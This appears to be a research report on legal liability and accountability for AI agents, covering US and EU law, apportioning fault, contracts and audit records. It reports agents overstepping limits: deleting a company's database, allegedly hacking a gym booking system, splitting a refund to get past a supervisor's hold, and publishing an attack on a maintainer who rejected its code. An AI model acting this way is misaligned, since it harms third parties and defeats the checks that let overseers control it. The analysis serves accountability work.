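Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants using software from Workday. He got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

US discrimination statutes cover an employer's "agents", in the older legal sense of people or companies that act on someone else's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, held that Workday could be one, because the plaintiff, Mobley, alleged that employers had handed over to its software the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants as the employer instructs. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination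 claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. To establish that, the applicants have to show that it screened out older people disproportionately, but not that anybody intended it to.

*Mobley v. Workday* matters for AI agents because the more a product decides for its customers, the harder it is for its vendor to avoid liability as a mere supplier of tools. But this argument depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not help someone whose records an agent had deleted.

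### Regulators and prosecutors

A public authority can sometimes act when the person harmed cannot. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

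On 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as independent actors, which he sees as a way for companies to avoid liability. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him comparing agents to tools: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody wonders what to do about the tool. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, concludes that responsibility will fall on those who designed an agent's instructions, granted its authority and controlled the evidence.

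Ferguson's comparison works best when the agent does as it was told, and nobody told the agents at PocketOS or OpenAI to do what they did. But his conclusion holds without it, because a company can cause unfair injury by giving a tool too much access, whatever it told the tool to do. He thinks it is too early for new laws, and his remarks are not a ruling, but they suggest how the FTC might use its existing powers. By the end of September, the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for safety.

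Two years earlier, Ferguson had dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought it wrong to penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. His two positions are compatible because in the recent incidents the companies' own agents caused the trouble.

The person harmed cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the FTC can obtain refunds only in some cases. State consumer laws often allow private lawsuits, but they mainly protect people who bought something, and a stranger harmed by someone else's agent has not bought anything.

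The main US criminal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. An agent is not a person, and the people behind it may not have intended any break-in. This also affects whether victims can get compensation, because they can sue under the Act only if someone has violated it.

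The requirement of intent rules out fewer prosecutions than it may appear to. A user who tells an agent to break into a system has the necessary intent, even if the agent carries out the break-in. Some crimes require only recklessness or gross carelessness. For example, a prosecutor charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide although she never meant to hurt anyone. Criminal law leaves the largest gap for harms like hacking, which legislators made criminal only when deliberate because people rarely break into computers by accident.

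### One harm, two legal systems

A small incident in Australia shows how these rules combine. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else to make room.

If this had happened in California, the woman who lost her place could probably get her money back from the gym under her contract. A negligence claim against the man or the agent's developer would probably fail because she suffered pure economic loss, and AB 316 would not change that. The EU directive would not apply either, but national law might. French negligence law has no general bar on claims for economic loss, while the main German rule protects interests such as health and property but not money as such.

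Suppose the agent had taken a patient's place in the queue for a hospital scan, and her illness got worse while she waited. This is a personal injury, so both routes are open to her, but each could still fail at several points.

| What she must establish | Negligence in California | The EU directive, where national law applies it |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant | The user, the agent's developer and perhaps the model's developer | The maker of the agent, and the maker of the model if the model was defective; **the user is not covered** |
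| Fault or defect | A lack of ordinary care. **The user only asked for an appointment**, so the developer's missing safeguards are a better target | No fault needed. Breaking into a hospital's system to book a scan may be an "obvious malfunction" |
| Causation | That an earlier scan would probably have prevented the deterioration. **This may be impossible to show** | The same, and **the presumption for typical harm may not help**, because illness is not a typical result of a bad booking |
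| An answer to the defences | The developer cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, but **can argue that it could not foresee a break-in** | The hospital's weak security does not reduce the maker's liability to her, but **most countries keep the defence for undiscoverable defects** |

Her position is better under the directive, mainly because she does not have to show what a careful developer would have done. The directive helps her less on the medical question, although a court could accept a lower standard of proof there if it found the question excessively difficult. Under either system she also has to discover that an agent took her appointment, and she might assume instead that the hospital had made a mistake.

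### Should the law change?

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, can deal with AI agents if legislators and courts adjust it in places. He criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new law. Courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with proper treatment. He argues that most AI systems resemble ordinary products, and that the special difficulties arise with very complex or opaque systems and with those that mainly benefit people other than the ones who pay for them.

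One adjustment Herbosch proposes is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its design, from a design defect, which affects the whole product line. The classification matters because liability for manufacturing defects is strict, while for design defects many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. Under Herbosch's proposal, claimants would not have to show that a better model could have been designed, but they would still have to show that the data was inadequate.

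His case is persuasive for the injured patient, who faces the familiar difficulties with causation. It is less helpful for the woman who lost her gym class. Tort law usually rejects claims like hers, with good reason, since one mistake can cost thousands of people small sums. But agents may make such losses much more common.

Others want strict liability, which requires no fault. As Herbosch notes, the law professor Renee Henson has proposed treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever runs a model liable, under both criminal and civil law, for everything it does. It argues that companies would then invest far more in safeguards and could not avoid liability by using someone else's open model.

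Another advantage of strict liability is that it would compensate victims even when there is a moral responsibility gap, where everyone took reasonable care and nobody deserves blame. But the rule must make a suitable party liable. If "whoever runs the model" means the company whose computers host it, that company would have to pay for harm caused by the marketplace's outdated policy file, which it could neither see nor correct. If it means the business that deploys the agent, the company that trained the model loses much of its reason to make it safer. And a private individual who runs an open model at home may be unable to pay.

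Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, worries that liability could discourage the companies that build the most advanced models from doing the research that safety depends on. Society relies on these companies to discover what their models might do wrong, but a company that investigates and discloses a danger may be supplying evidence for future lawsuits. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check the companies' work in advance. The EU's disclosure rule only partly meets this concern, because a court can penalise a company for withholding a study but cannot order it to hand over one it never carried out.

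A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center has looked for guidance in medieval English law on animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes its "canine agentic framework", which sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody can answer for them:

- **Ordinary dogs** pose little risk and have an owner, who must put right any harm. New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses false legal advice, belongs here.
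- **Dangerous dogs** have an owner but need closer regulation. An example is a system that prioritises emergency patients.
- **Foxes** are low-risk and ownerless, like an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed. Society mostly tolerates them.
- **Wolves** are dangerous and beyond anyone's control. Medieval communities exterminated them.

The framework usefully separates danger from the question of who will pay. It does not specify what a claimant must prove, and some cases are hard to classify. Farrar treats the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but everyone knows whose agents they were. They look more like dangerous dogs that got out, where the usual response is to pursue the owner.

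English law later made the keeper of a normally tame animal strictly liable for an attack only if he already knew that this particular animal was vicious. A similar rule for AI agents would leave the first victim of each new kind of failure without compensation unless she could prove negligence. It would also raise the question of whether one company's incident counts as a warning to all the others.

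The White House prefers lawsuits to new regulations, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members of Congress are instead drafting bills, including Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. The Act would set up a federal framework for agents that act for consumers, according to *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

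Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. American rules partly support this. A model's developer usually has no contract with the victim and may not know what tools its customer has connected, and a court may not regard the model as a product. AB 316 stops the developer from blaming the model, but the claimant still has to show what the developer did wrong.

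The gap is narrower in the EU, where a person injured by an agent can sue the maker of a defective model directly, without proving fault. The maker can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in the design of the finished product, or in instructions from the company that built that product. In the PocketOS incident, for example, Anthropic might have pointed to Cursor's guardrails. The claimant would then have to show that a model that deletes a database on a guess is itself defective.

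## How is responsibility divided among developer, deployer, operator and user?

How much each party should answer for when an agent does harm depends partly on what it controlled and what it could have foreseen.

### What each party controls

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. At the marketplace, the support-systems team set both, while the company that trained the model shaped only how the model behaves within them.

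Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) observe in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* that authority over an agent may be spread across prompts, program code, configuration and logs. A developer who ships an agent with a "delete" tool supplies a capability, and an operator who connects the tool to a live account and lets it run unattended supplies the authority to use it. If the tool runs unattended by default, the developer has supplied some of the authority too.

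| Party | What it controls | What it is well placed to foresee | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and the model's general tendencies | How often the model takes risky shortcuts in tests | A customer's tools, files and passwords |
| Developer of the agent product | The harness, default limits and warnings | How customers tend to configure and misuse the product | What a mistake would cost a particular customer |
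| Deployer | Whether to use an agent, for which tasks, and how many staff supervise it | Who would be hurt by an error | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Operator | Credentials, tools, instructions, limits and the off switch | The results of an outdated file or an overly powerful password | Changes the developer makes to the model |
| User | The request, and sometimes a confirmation | Whether the request is honest and clear | The settings, and the other people affected |
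| Tool provider | What a command does on arrival, and whether anyone can undo it | That some commands will be mistakes | Why the agent sent the command |

The last row covers Railway, which fits none of the usual four roles. IMDA's supply-chain diagram includes "tooling providers", whose services agents call. Lo and colleagues' work suggests a technical reason for treating these providers separately. They prove that a harness of their design keeps an agent within its limits whatever the model returns, provided that the harness's checks are correct and every action passes through them. The proof does not cover what an approved tool then does. At PocketOS, a faultless harness could have approved the deletion of one volume, and Railway's system would still have deleted the backups with it.

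A company can have several of these roles, and EU law can turn a deployer that changes a system into its provider. But the deployer usually knows best how much harm an error would do. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, prepared to let an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A company that only supplied the model could not have sorted these requests, because it would not know which of Dayos's changes are reversible.

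### Four principles that can disagree

A party is responsible for what it could have changed under the principle of **control**, and for what it could have expected under the principle of **foresight**. The principle of **benefit** puts the costs of an activity on whoever profits from it, and is one traditional reason for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for a fourth principle, **cheapest prevention**, which puts the cost of accidents on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost, giving that party a reason to avoid them in future.

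Control, foresight and ease of prevention all point to the marketplace as responsible for the lamp refund, since someone there could have replaced the policy file in a minute. Benefit mostly points there too, because the agent saves the marketplace a clerk's wages, although the customer, who only asked for the refund, gained the most from it.

The principles conflict more when applied to the PocketOS deletion and to the case of the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him a place.

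| Principle | PocketOS deletion | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|
| Control | PocketOS over where it kept the token; Railway over what a deletion did | The agent's developer over its safeguards; the man over his request |
| Foresight | Anthropic and Cursor, which could expect some destructive commands | The developer, if tests had shown similar behaviour |
| Benefit | PocketOS and the companies that sold it their services | The man, who got the place |
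| Cheapest prevention | Railway, which already had a grace period on its dashboard | Possibly the booking company, by fixing the weakness |

Each principle has a flaw if used alone. A business can reduce its control by dismissing the people who supervise its agent, so it makes more sense to judge it by the control it could reasonably have kept. Likewise, a developer that never studies its agent's failures will foresee fewer of them, which is why the test in negligence law is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. Nearly everyone in the supply chain benefits from the agent, and the benefit principle doesn't specify what any of them should have done.

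Assigning responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost can place it on someone who did nothing wrong, or even on the victim. PocketOS, for example, could have kept a copy of its database with another company for little money. The principle is also prone to hindsight bias, because a delay on deletions looks like an easy precaution once everyone knows which command it should have delayed.

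The principles are more useful for answering separate questions than for producing one combined score. Control and foresight matter most for blame, since they are close to the conditions for moral responsibility that Porter and colleagues set out. Cheapest prevention is a better guide to who should pay, because making someone pay is partly meant to prevent the next accident. Benefit seems most useful for losses that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

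### How courts divide a loss

Under comparative fault, a court or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose a clinic's agent wrongly cancels a treatment and the patient loses £100,000. The court puts 60% of the fault on the clinic, 30% on the agent's developer and 10% on the patient, who ignored a message about the cancellation. She can recover £90,000, which is her loss minus her own 10% share.

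If the clinic is bankrupt, the amount the patient recovers depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient gets only the developer's £30,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole £90,000 from the developer. The developer can then claim a £60,000 contribution from the clinic, but a bankrupt clinic will not pay it. Both rules leave the percentages unchanged but differ in who bears the risk that a defendant has no money.

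That risk is real in a market where small firms build agents on large companies' models. Under the EU's product liability directive, manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can seek full compensation from the one that can afford to pay, provided its component was also defective. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

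### Benavides v. Tesla

Juries have no formula for assigning percentages of responsibility. The best-known recent case in which a jury divided responsibility between an automated product's maker and its user involved a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to find his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

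In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but Florida law allows juries to assign fault to people who are not defendants. A defendant in Florida generally pays only its own share of the damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. If those sums are 33% of the total, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million.

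The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are not a share of the loss. Tesla, with a third of the responsibility, therefore owes almost twice the entire loss. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, the judge told jurors to consider Tesla's knowledge of the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards, which U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists while arguing for Tesla:

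- a geographical limit that would have kept Autopilot off that road;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

All three safeguards are default limits that only a developer can build in. The Chamber replies that none was customary in 2019, that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that broader automatic braking would have made cars stop for nonexistent hazards. The last point is a real drawback of one safeguard. The argument from custom is weaker, because the standard in the Florida statute the Chamber cites is the technical knowledge of the time, and a safeguard can be technically possible before competitors adopt it.

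The 67% and 33% are hard to interpret. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, points out that the case went to trial only on strict liability. The jury was therefore comparing a driver's carelessness with a product's defect, and these have no common unit. The percentages record the jury's view of a fair division, and would not help another jury divide responsibility between, say, Cursor and PocketOS.

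The effect of the percentages also depends on who was hurt. According to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% responsible would have received nothing in most states if he had sued over his own injuries. A business harmed by its own agent is in a similar position. If a jury found PocketOS mainly at fault for leaving the token where the agent could find it, the company might recover nothing in many states, but an outsider harmed by the same deletion could still have a claim.

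In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation challenges only the punitive damages, so if the court accepted only the Foundation's arguments, the 67% and 33% shares of fault would stand. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

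### What contracts change

Companies in a supply chain can divide liability among themselves by contract. A cap limits what one company owes another, and an indemnity obliges one to cover another's losses. Neither binds an injured person who did not sign the contract.

Suppose a court holds the marketplace and its agent vendor jointly liable for £100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on the vendor. Their contract caps the vendor's liability to the marketplace, including for contribution claims, at £10,000, the price of a year's subscription. If the injured person collects the full amount from the marketplace, the marketplace can recover only £10,000 from the vendor. It therefore bears 90% of the loss, although the court found it only 30% at fault.

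Bargaining power shapes such terms at least as much as efficiency does, though in theory well-informed companies would use them to put each risk on whoever could prevent it most cheaply. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents and liability, observes that businesses further down the chain often carry an unjust share of the legal burden because they negotiate from a weaker position. A large bank like JPMorgan can easily impose its rule that clients bear the losses their agents cause. That rule might be reasonable when the client's agent sent a payment the client now regrets, but it would be harder to defend if the bank's own system had ignored a limit the client had set.

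IMDA advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable if gaps remain. This advice is sound, but deployers also have to check the limit on what the vendor would pay if it broke its promises. For example, a guarantee that the agent will never exceed a refund limit is worth little if the vendor's maximum payment is less than the agent could wrongly refund in an afternoon.

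### Can a formula set the shares?

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of how much a party's choice mattered to an outcome. The party's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made its choice decisive. The degree is 1 if the choice was already decisive and 0 if no such changes could have made it decisive.

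Suppose two supervisors both approve the wrongful £150 lamp refund. If the harness requires both approvals, either supervisor could have stopped the payment by refusing, with no other change needed, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. If one approval is enough, either supervisor's refusal would have stopped the payment only if the other had also refused. That is one other change, so *k* = 1 and each scores 1/2.

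These scores can't be used as shares of the £150 because they don't always add up to 1. When the harness requires both approvals, they add up to 2, so multiplying each by the loss would collect £300. They happen to add up to 1 when a single approval is enough, but if three supervisors all approved and the rule required two approvals, each would score 1/2, for a total of 3/2.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide a fixed total. For an all-or-nothing loss, it works like this:

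1. List every order in which the parties' contributions could have arrived.
2. In each order, charge the whole loss to the party whose contribution completes the conditions for the harm.
3. Average each party's charge over all the orders.

The two supervisors can approve the payment in either order. If the harness requires both approvals, the second completes the harm; if it requires only one, the first does. Under either rule, each supervisor completes the harm in one of the two orders and owes £75. The Shapley value therefore does not reflect whether each supervisor could have stopped the payment alone, which the degree of responsibility does.

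We can add the employee who left the old policy in the file and assume that the harm required both that policy and at least one supervisor's approval. The three people's actions can be ordered in six ways. The employee's action completes the harm in four of these orders, and each supervisor's approval completes it in one.

| Set-up | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares of £150 |
|---|---|---|
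| Both approvals needed | 1 and 1 | £75 and £75 |
| One approval enough | 1/2 and 1/2 | £75 and £75 |
| Old file, plus at least one approval | Employee 1; supervisors 1/2 each | Employee £100; supervisors £25 each |

The Shapley shares depend heavily on which parties are listed. Suppose the employee's manager should have checked the file and would have corrected it. With the manager included, the employee and manager owe £62.50 each and the supervisors £12.50 each. The people responsible for the file now owe £125 between them instead of £100, although nothing about the refund has changed. With agents, the parties could similarly argue about whether to count the model developer and the harness maker separately.

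Neither number reflects how careful a party was. A supervisor whose screen didn't show that the returns window had closed scores the same as one who saw the warning and ignored it. Chockler and Halpern account for this with the degree of blame, which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. If a supervisor's approval was decisive and she thought there was a 10% chance that the refund was wrong, her degree of blame is 0.1. If the information on her screen should have made her 90% sure it was wrong, an investigator could use that belief instead and get 0.9. But someone still has to decide what she ought to have believed, which the parties would already have been disputing.

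### Moving responsibility to an authorised company

Legislators can settle some of these arguments in advance. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs official authorisation before it may drive itself on British roads. As Interface explains, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives itself. The company behind the technology is responsible instead. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer compensates the injured person promptly and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

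The driver can become responsible again when the vehicle hands back control, but only after adequate time or warning. The Act would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot only assists a driver, who must keep watching the road.

The Interface brief proposes a similar scale for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy. The user would bear most of the liability for an agent that does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the developer would bear more for one that decides and acts largely alone. The brief is less clear about level 3, where responsibility starts to shift according to its summary but stays with the user according to its later discussion. It also acknowledges that nobody yet has a good way to measure an agent's autonomy.

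There are several obstacles to applying the Act's approach to general-purpose agents:

- **The task has no boundary.** Driving is complicated, but it is one activity, and people broadly agree on what competent driving looks like. No similar standard covers an agent that might book a holiday in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon.
- **Nobody has authorised the agent.** Someone who buys an authorised car can rely on an official check. Interface points out that agents have no equivalent, so users have to take more care in choosing one.
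- **Users might become careless.** If less control always meant less liability, people could escape responsibility by choosing the most autonomous agent available. Interface therefore wants neither users nor developers to be fully off the hook.
- **Handing back control takes time.** PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

The Act is also hard to apply to agents because it was written for vehicles that passengers do not redesign. A business that deploys an agent chooses its tools, writes its instructions and gives it passwords, so the business should keep some responsibility for the results. An agent's level of autonomy can also change between tasks, as when a programmer switches Claude Code out of plan mode.

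The approach could work for narrower products. A regulator could authorise a refund agent with fixed tools and a fixed spending limit, and make its developer answer for any payment above that limit. The insurance rule seems easier to transfer than the rest, because the injured person receives money before anyone works out each party's share of responsibility. It would still require deployers to buy insurance, and insurers would need enough data on agents' failures to set a price. There is also not much evidence yet about how well the British arrangement works. Self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads when Interface published its brief in April 2025.

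### Keeping responsibility with the deployer

Singapore has taken nearly the opposite approach. Under IMDA's framework, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. Singapore launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published a revised version in May. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations are legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the framework.

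IMDA suggests that, within an organisation, leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. One of its examples is a system at the accounting firm PwC Singapore that drafts parts of internal reports. A named owner confirms that the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, and specialists check each draft. The technical team watches for changes in the underlying model, which users would be unlikely to notice.

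This is a division of tasks, or what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. It does not determine anyone's share of a loss. But it would have addressed the most obvious failure behind the lamp refund if it had led the marketplace to give one person the job of keeping the policy file current and enough time to do it.

Keeping the deployer accountable also helps outsiders. The seller knows which marketplace took her £80, but she may not know who trained the model. The drawback is that developers then face pressure largely through their customers' contracts. IMDA tells deployers to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and for passwords limited to particular operations. If deployers cannot get these, it tells them to consider another supplier, an in-house system or a more limited use. A large bank can insist on getting them, but a small marketplace may have to give its agent less to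 do.

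## What records are needed to trace an action to those who must answer for it?

The seller sees that £80 has gone from her balance. Before anyone can answer for it, somebody has to trace the payment back to the people who made it possible. Each step depends on a record that somebody chose to keep before anything went wrong.

### Working back from the lamp refund

| Question | Record that answers it | What goes wrong without it |
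|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The payment system's entry, with the amount, order and time | The seller cannot show which refund cost her the money |
| Which tool call did it? | The harness's log of the call, its details and its result, with the payment's reference number | A clerk might have issued the refund by hand |
| Which model did it, and what was it working from? | The model's version, its instructions and the text of the policy file at that moment | Once someone corrects the file, nobody can show what the agent read |
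| Under whose credential? | The payment system's record of who logged in | Agents and clerks who share a password look the same |
| Who granted the authority? | A dated note of who set the £100 rule, for which agent and until when | The rule seems to have no author |
| Who or what judged the refund? | The rule the harness applied and the result, or the supervisor's name and what her screen showed | A careful approval looks the same as no check at all |

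The policy text is probably the easiest of these records to lose, because a log may show only that the agent fetched "the returns policy". It is also the record that connects the action to the employee who should have updated the file.

Different companies often hold the records, so the records also need a shared reference number. At PocketOS, the deletion command reached Railway with a valid token that Crane had created. Such a token doesn't show whether its owner or an agent is using it, so Railway's records alone might have pointed to Crane.

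### Five conditions for a sound verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) sets out what must be true of an agent's records before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. It writes the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is what protects the record from alteration. Each item depends on a separate condition.

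Suppose a customer asks the marketplace's agent for a £150 refund, and the harness holds it for a supervisor. The agent then makes two refunds of £75 on the same order, and both go through automatically. The marketplace's policy is that nobody may receive more than £100 on one order without a supervisor's approval. An auditor ought to find that the agent broke this policy by splitting a refund the harness had held. The verdict fails differently depending on which condition is missing:

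- **Action recoverability:** the log shows two calls to the refund tool but not the amounts, so the auditor cannot say what the agent paid.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the log leaves out the held request for £150. The two payments could then be ordinary refunds for two damaged lamps.
- **Policy checkability:** the log has no field for approvals. A supervisor may have approved the total, so the auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied.
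- **Responsibility attribution:** the log names the agent's account, but not which helper agent proposed the split or who set a limit that applied to each payment instead of each order.
- **Evidence integrity:** the support-systems team, which wrote the £100 rule, can edit the log. Someone could have added an approval afterwards.

Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a policy requires a certain field, and no relevant step in the log has that field, no one can tell from the log whether the policy was followed, however many other events it contains. The marketplace therefore has to decide which rules it will want to check before it designs the log. The result covers only rules that software can check mechanically, such as "refunds over £100 need approval", and not a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer.

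The paper grades the integrity of records on four levels. At the first and lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows additions. At the third, each entry also carries a short code calculated from its own content and the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks the chain of codes. At the fourth, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the record without trusting the company that kept it. As with Wang's signed events, none of these protections guarantees that an entry is true.

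Accountability in Bovens's sense does not always require auditability, so Nian and colleagues go too far in claiming that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". The seller can take the marketplace to court over her contract with little more than a statement of her account, and under the EU directive a court can presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. Good records matter more when a forum has to find fault or divide it. But even with good records, the paper's verdict may identify only a component, such as a helper agent, which cannot answer to anyone, so the marketplace also needs to know which person or company is responsible for each component.

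The paper's experiments test parts of the scheme separately. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses rather than missing records, so they are little direct evidence of whether anyone could audit the projects.

The evidence that good logging adds little delay is stronger. Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped about six of 500 harmless calls. It also wrote signed, chained records. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible when a model takes a second or more to respond. However, Aegis recorded the immediate executor more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it.

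A third experiment tested a method for tracing text to agents when the logs are missing. The method leaves a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can identify which agent wrote each passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. With every agent identifier removed, it identified the right agent only 22–24% of the time. Other methods reached at most about 4%, but 24% is still far too low to support an accusation.

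The researchers built all three tools themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single working system.

### What public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which parts of an action's history an outsider could reconstruct.

| Feature | Clear | Partly clear |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 |
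| What trace its actions leave | 37 | 23 |
| Where a checkpoint stops it before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| Whether whoever checks the work is independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| How to undo or repair a mistake | 2 | 38 |
| How someone can challenge an action and get it reviewed | 1 | 28 |

Many of the "partly clear" documents mention human review or rollback but do not state when the review happens or what the rollback can restore. Only one document clearly describes a way to challenge an action, and it is a paper on AI design in general, not a description of an agent.

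These counts cannot show how common such controls are in products in use, or whether the controls work. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described the software around the model in detail, so the sample is not representative. A company may have an appeals process that it leaves out of its technical documents, and appeals are irrelevant to a paper introducing a new programming test. The pattern was similar in the 17 documents that were not research papers, but that is a small group. One person classified nearly all the documents, and no second person checked the classifications independently, which matters most for the large "partly clear" column.

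The audit does support the narrower point that engineers write about traces mainly as a debugging aid. A trace that helps a developer reproduce an error may be useless to the seller, who cannot see it and would not know which entry concerned her. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that affected people can quote. The marketplace could print the identifier beside the £80 deduction on the seller's statement, with the reason for the refund and the name of the team that reviews complaints. She would not need to see the customer's messages or the agent's instructions.

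### Finding out whose agent it was

The seller at least knows which marketplace to ask. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wants a person behind each contribution. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

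Shambaugh could see what the agent had done, but not who had set it running. The owner contacted him some days later but remained anonymous. By Shambaugh's account, the owner had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The owner may have had a perfect log of the agent's actions, but Shambaugh did not know whose log to ask for.

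*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it, its own identifier. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of one particular plane and not just its model. The identifier could link to the company running the system, to past incidents and to any agent that had created this one. Access to these details could be limited, so that Shambaugh might see only a number, while an authority investigating his complaint could obtain the owner's name.

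An identifier is useful only if other agents cannot copy it. Chan and colleagues therefore want the issuer to sign it and tie it to the session. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, so a website can verify which product sent them. Resolving a complaint may also require identifying the session and the person behind it.

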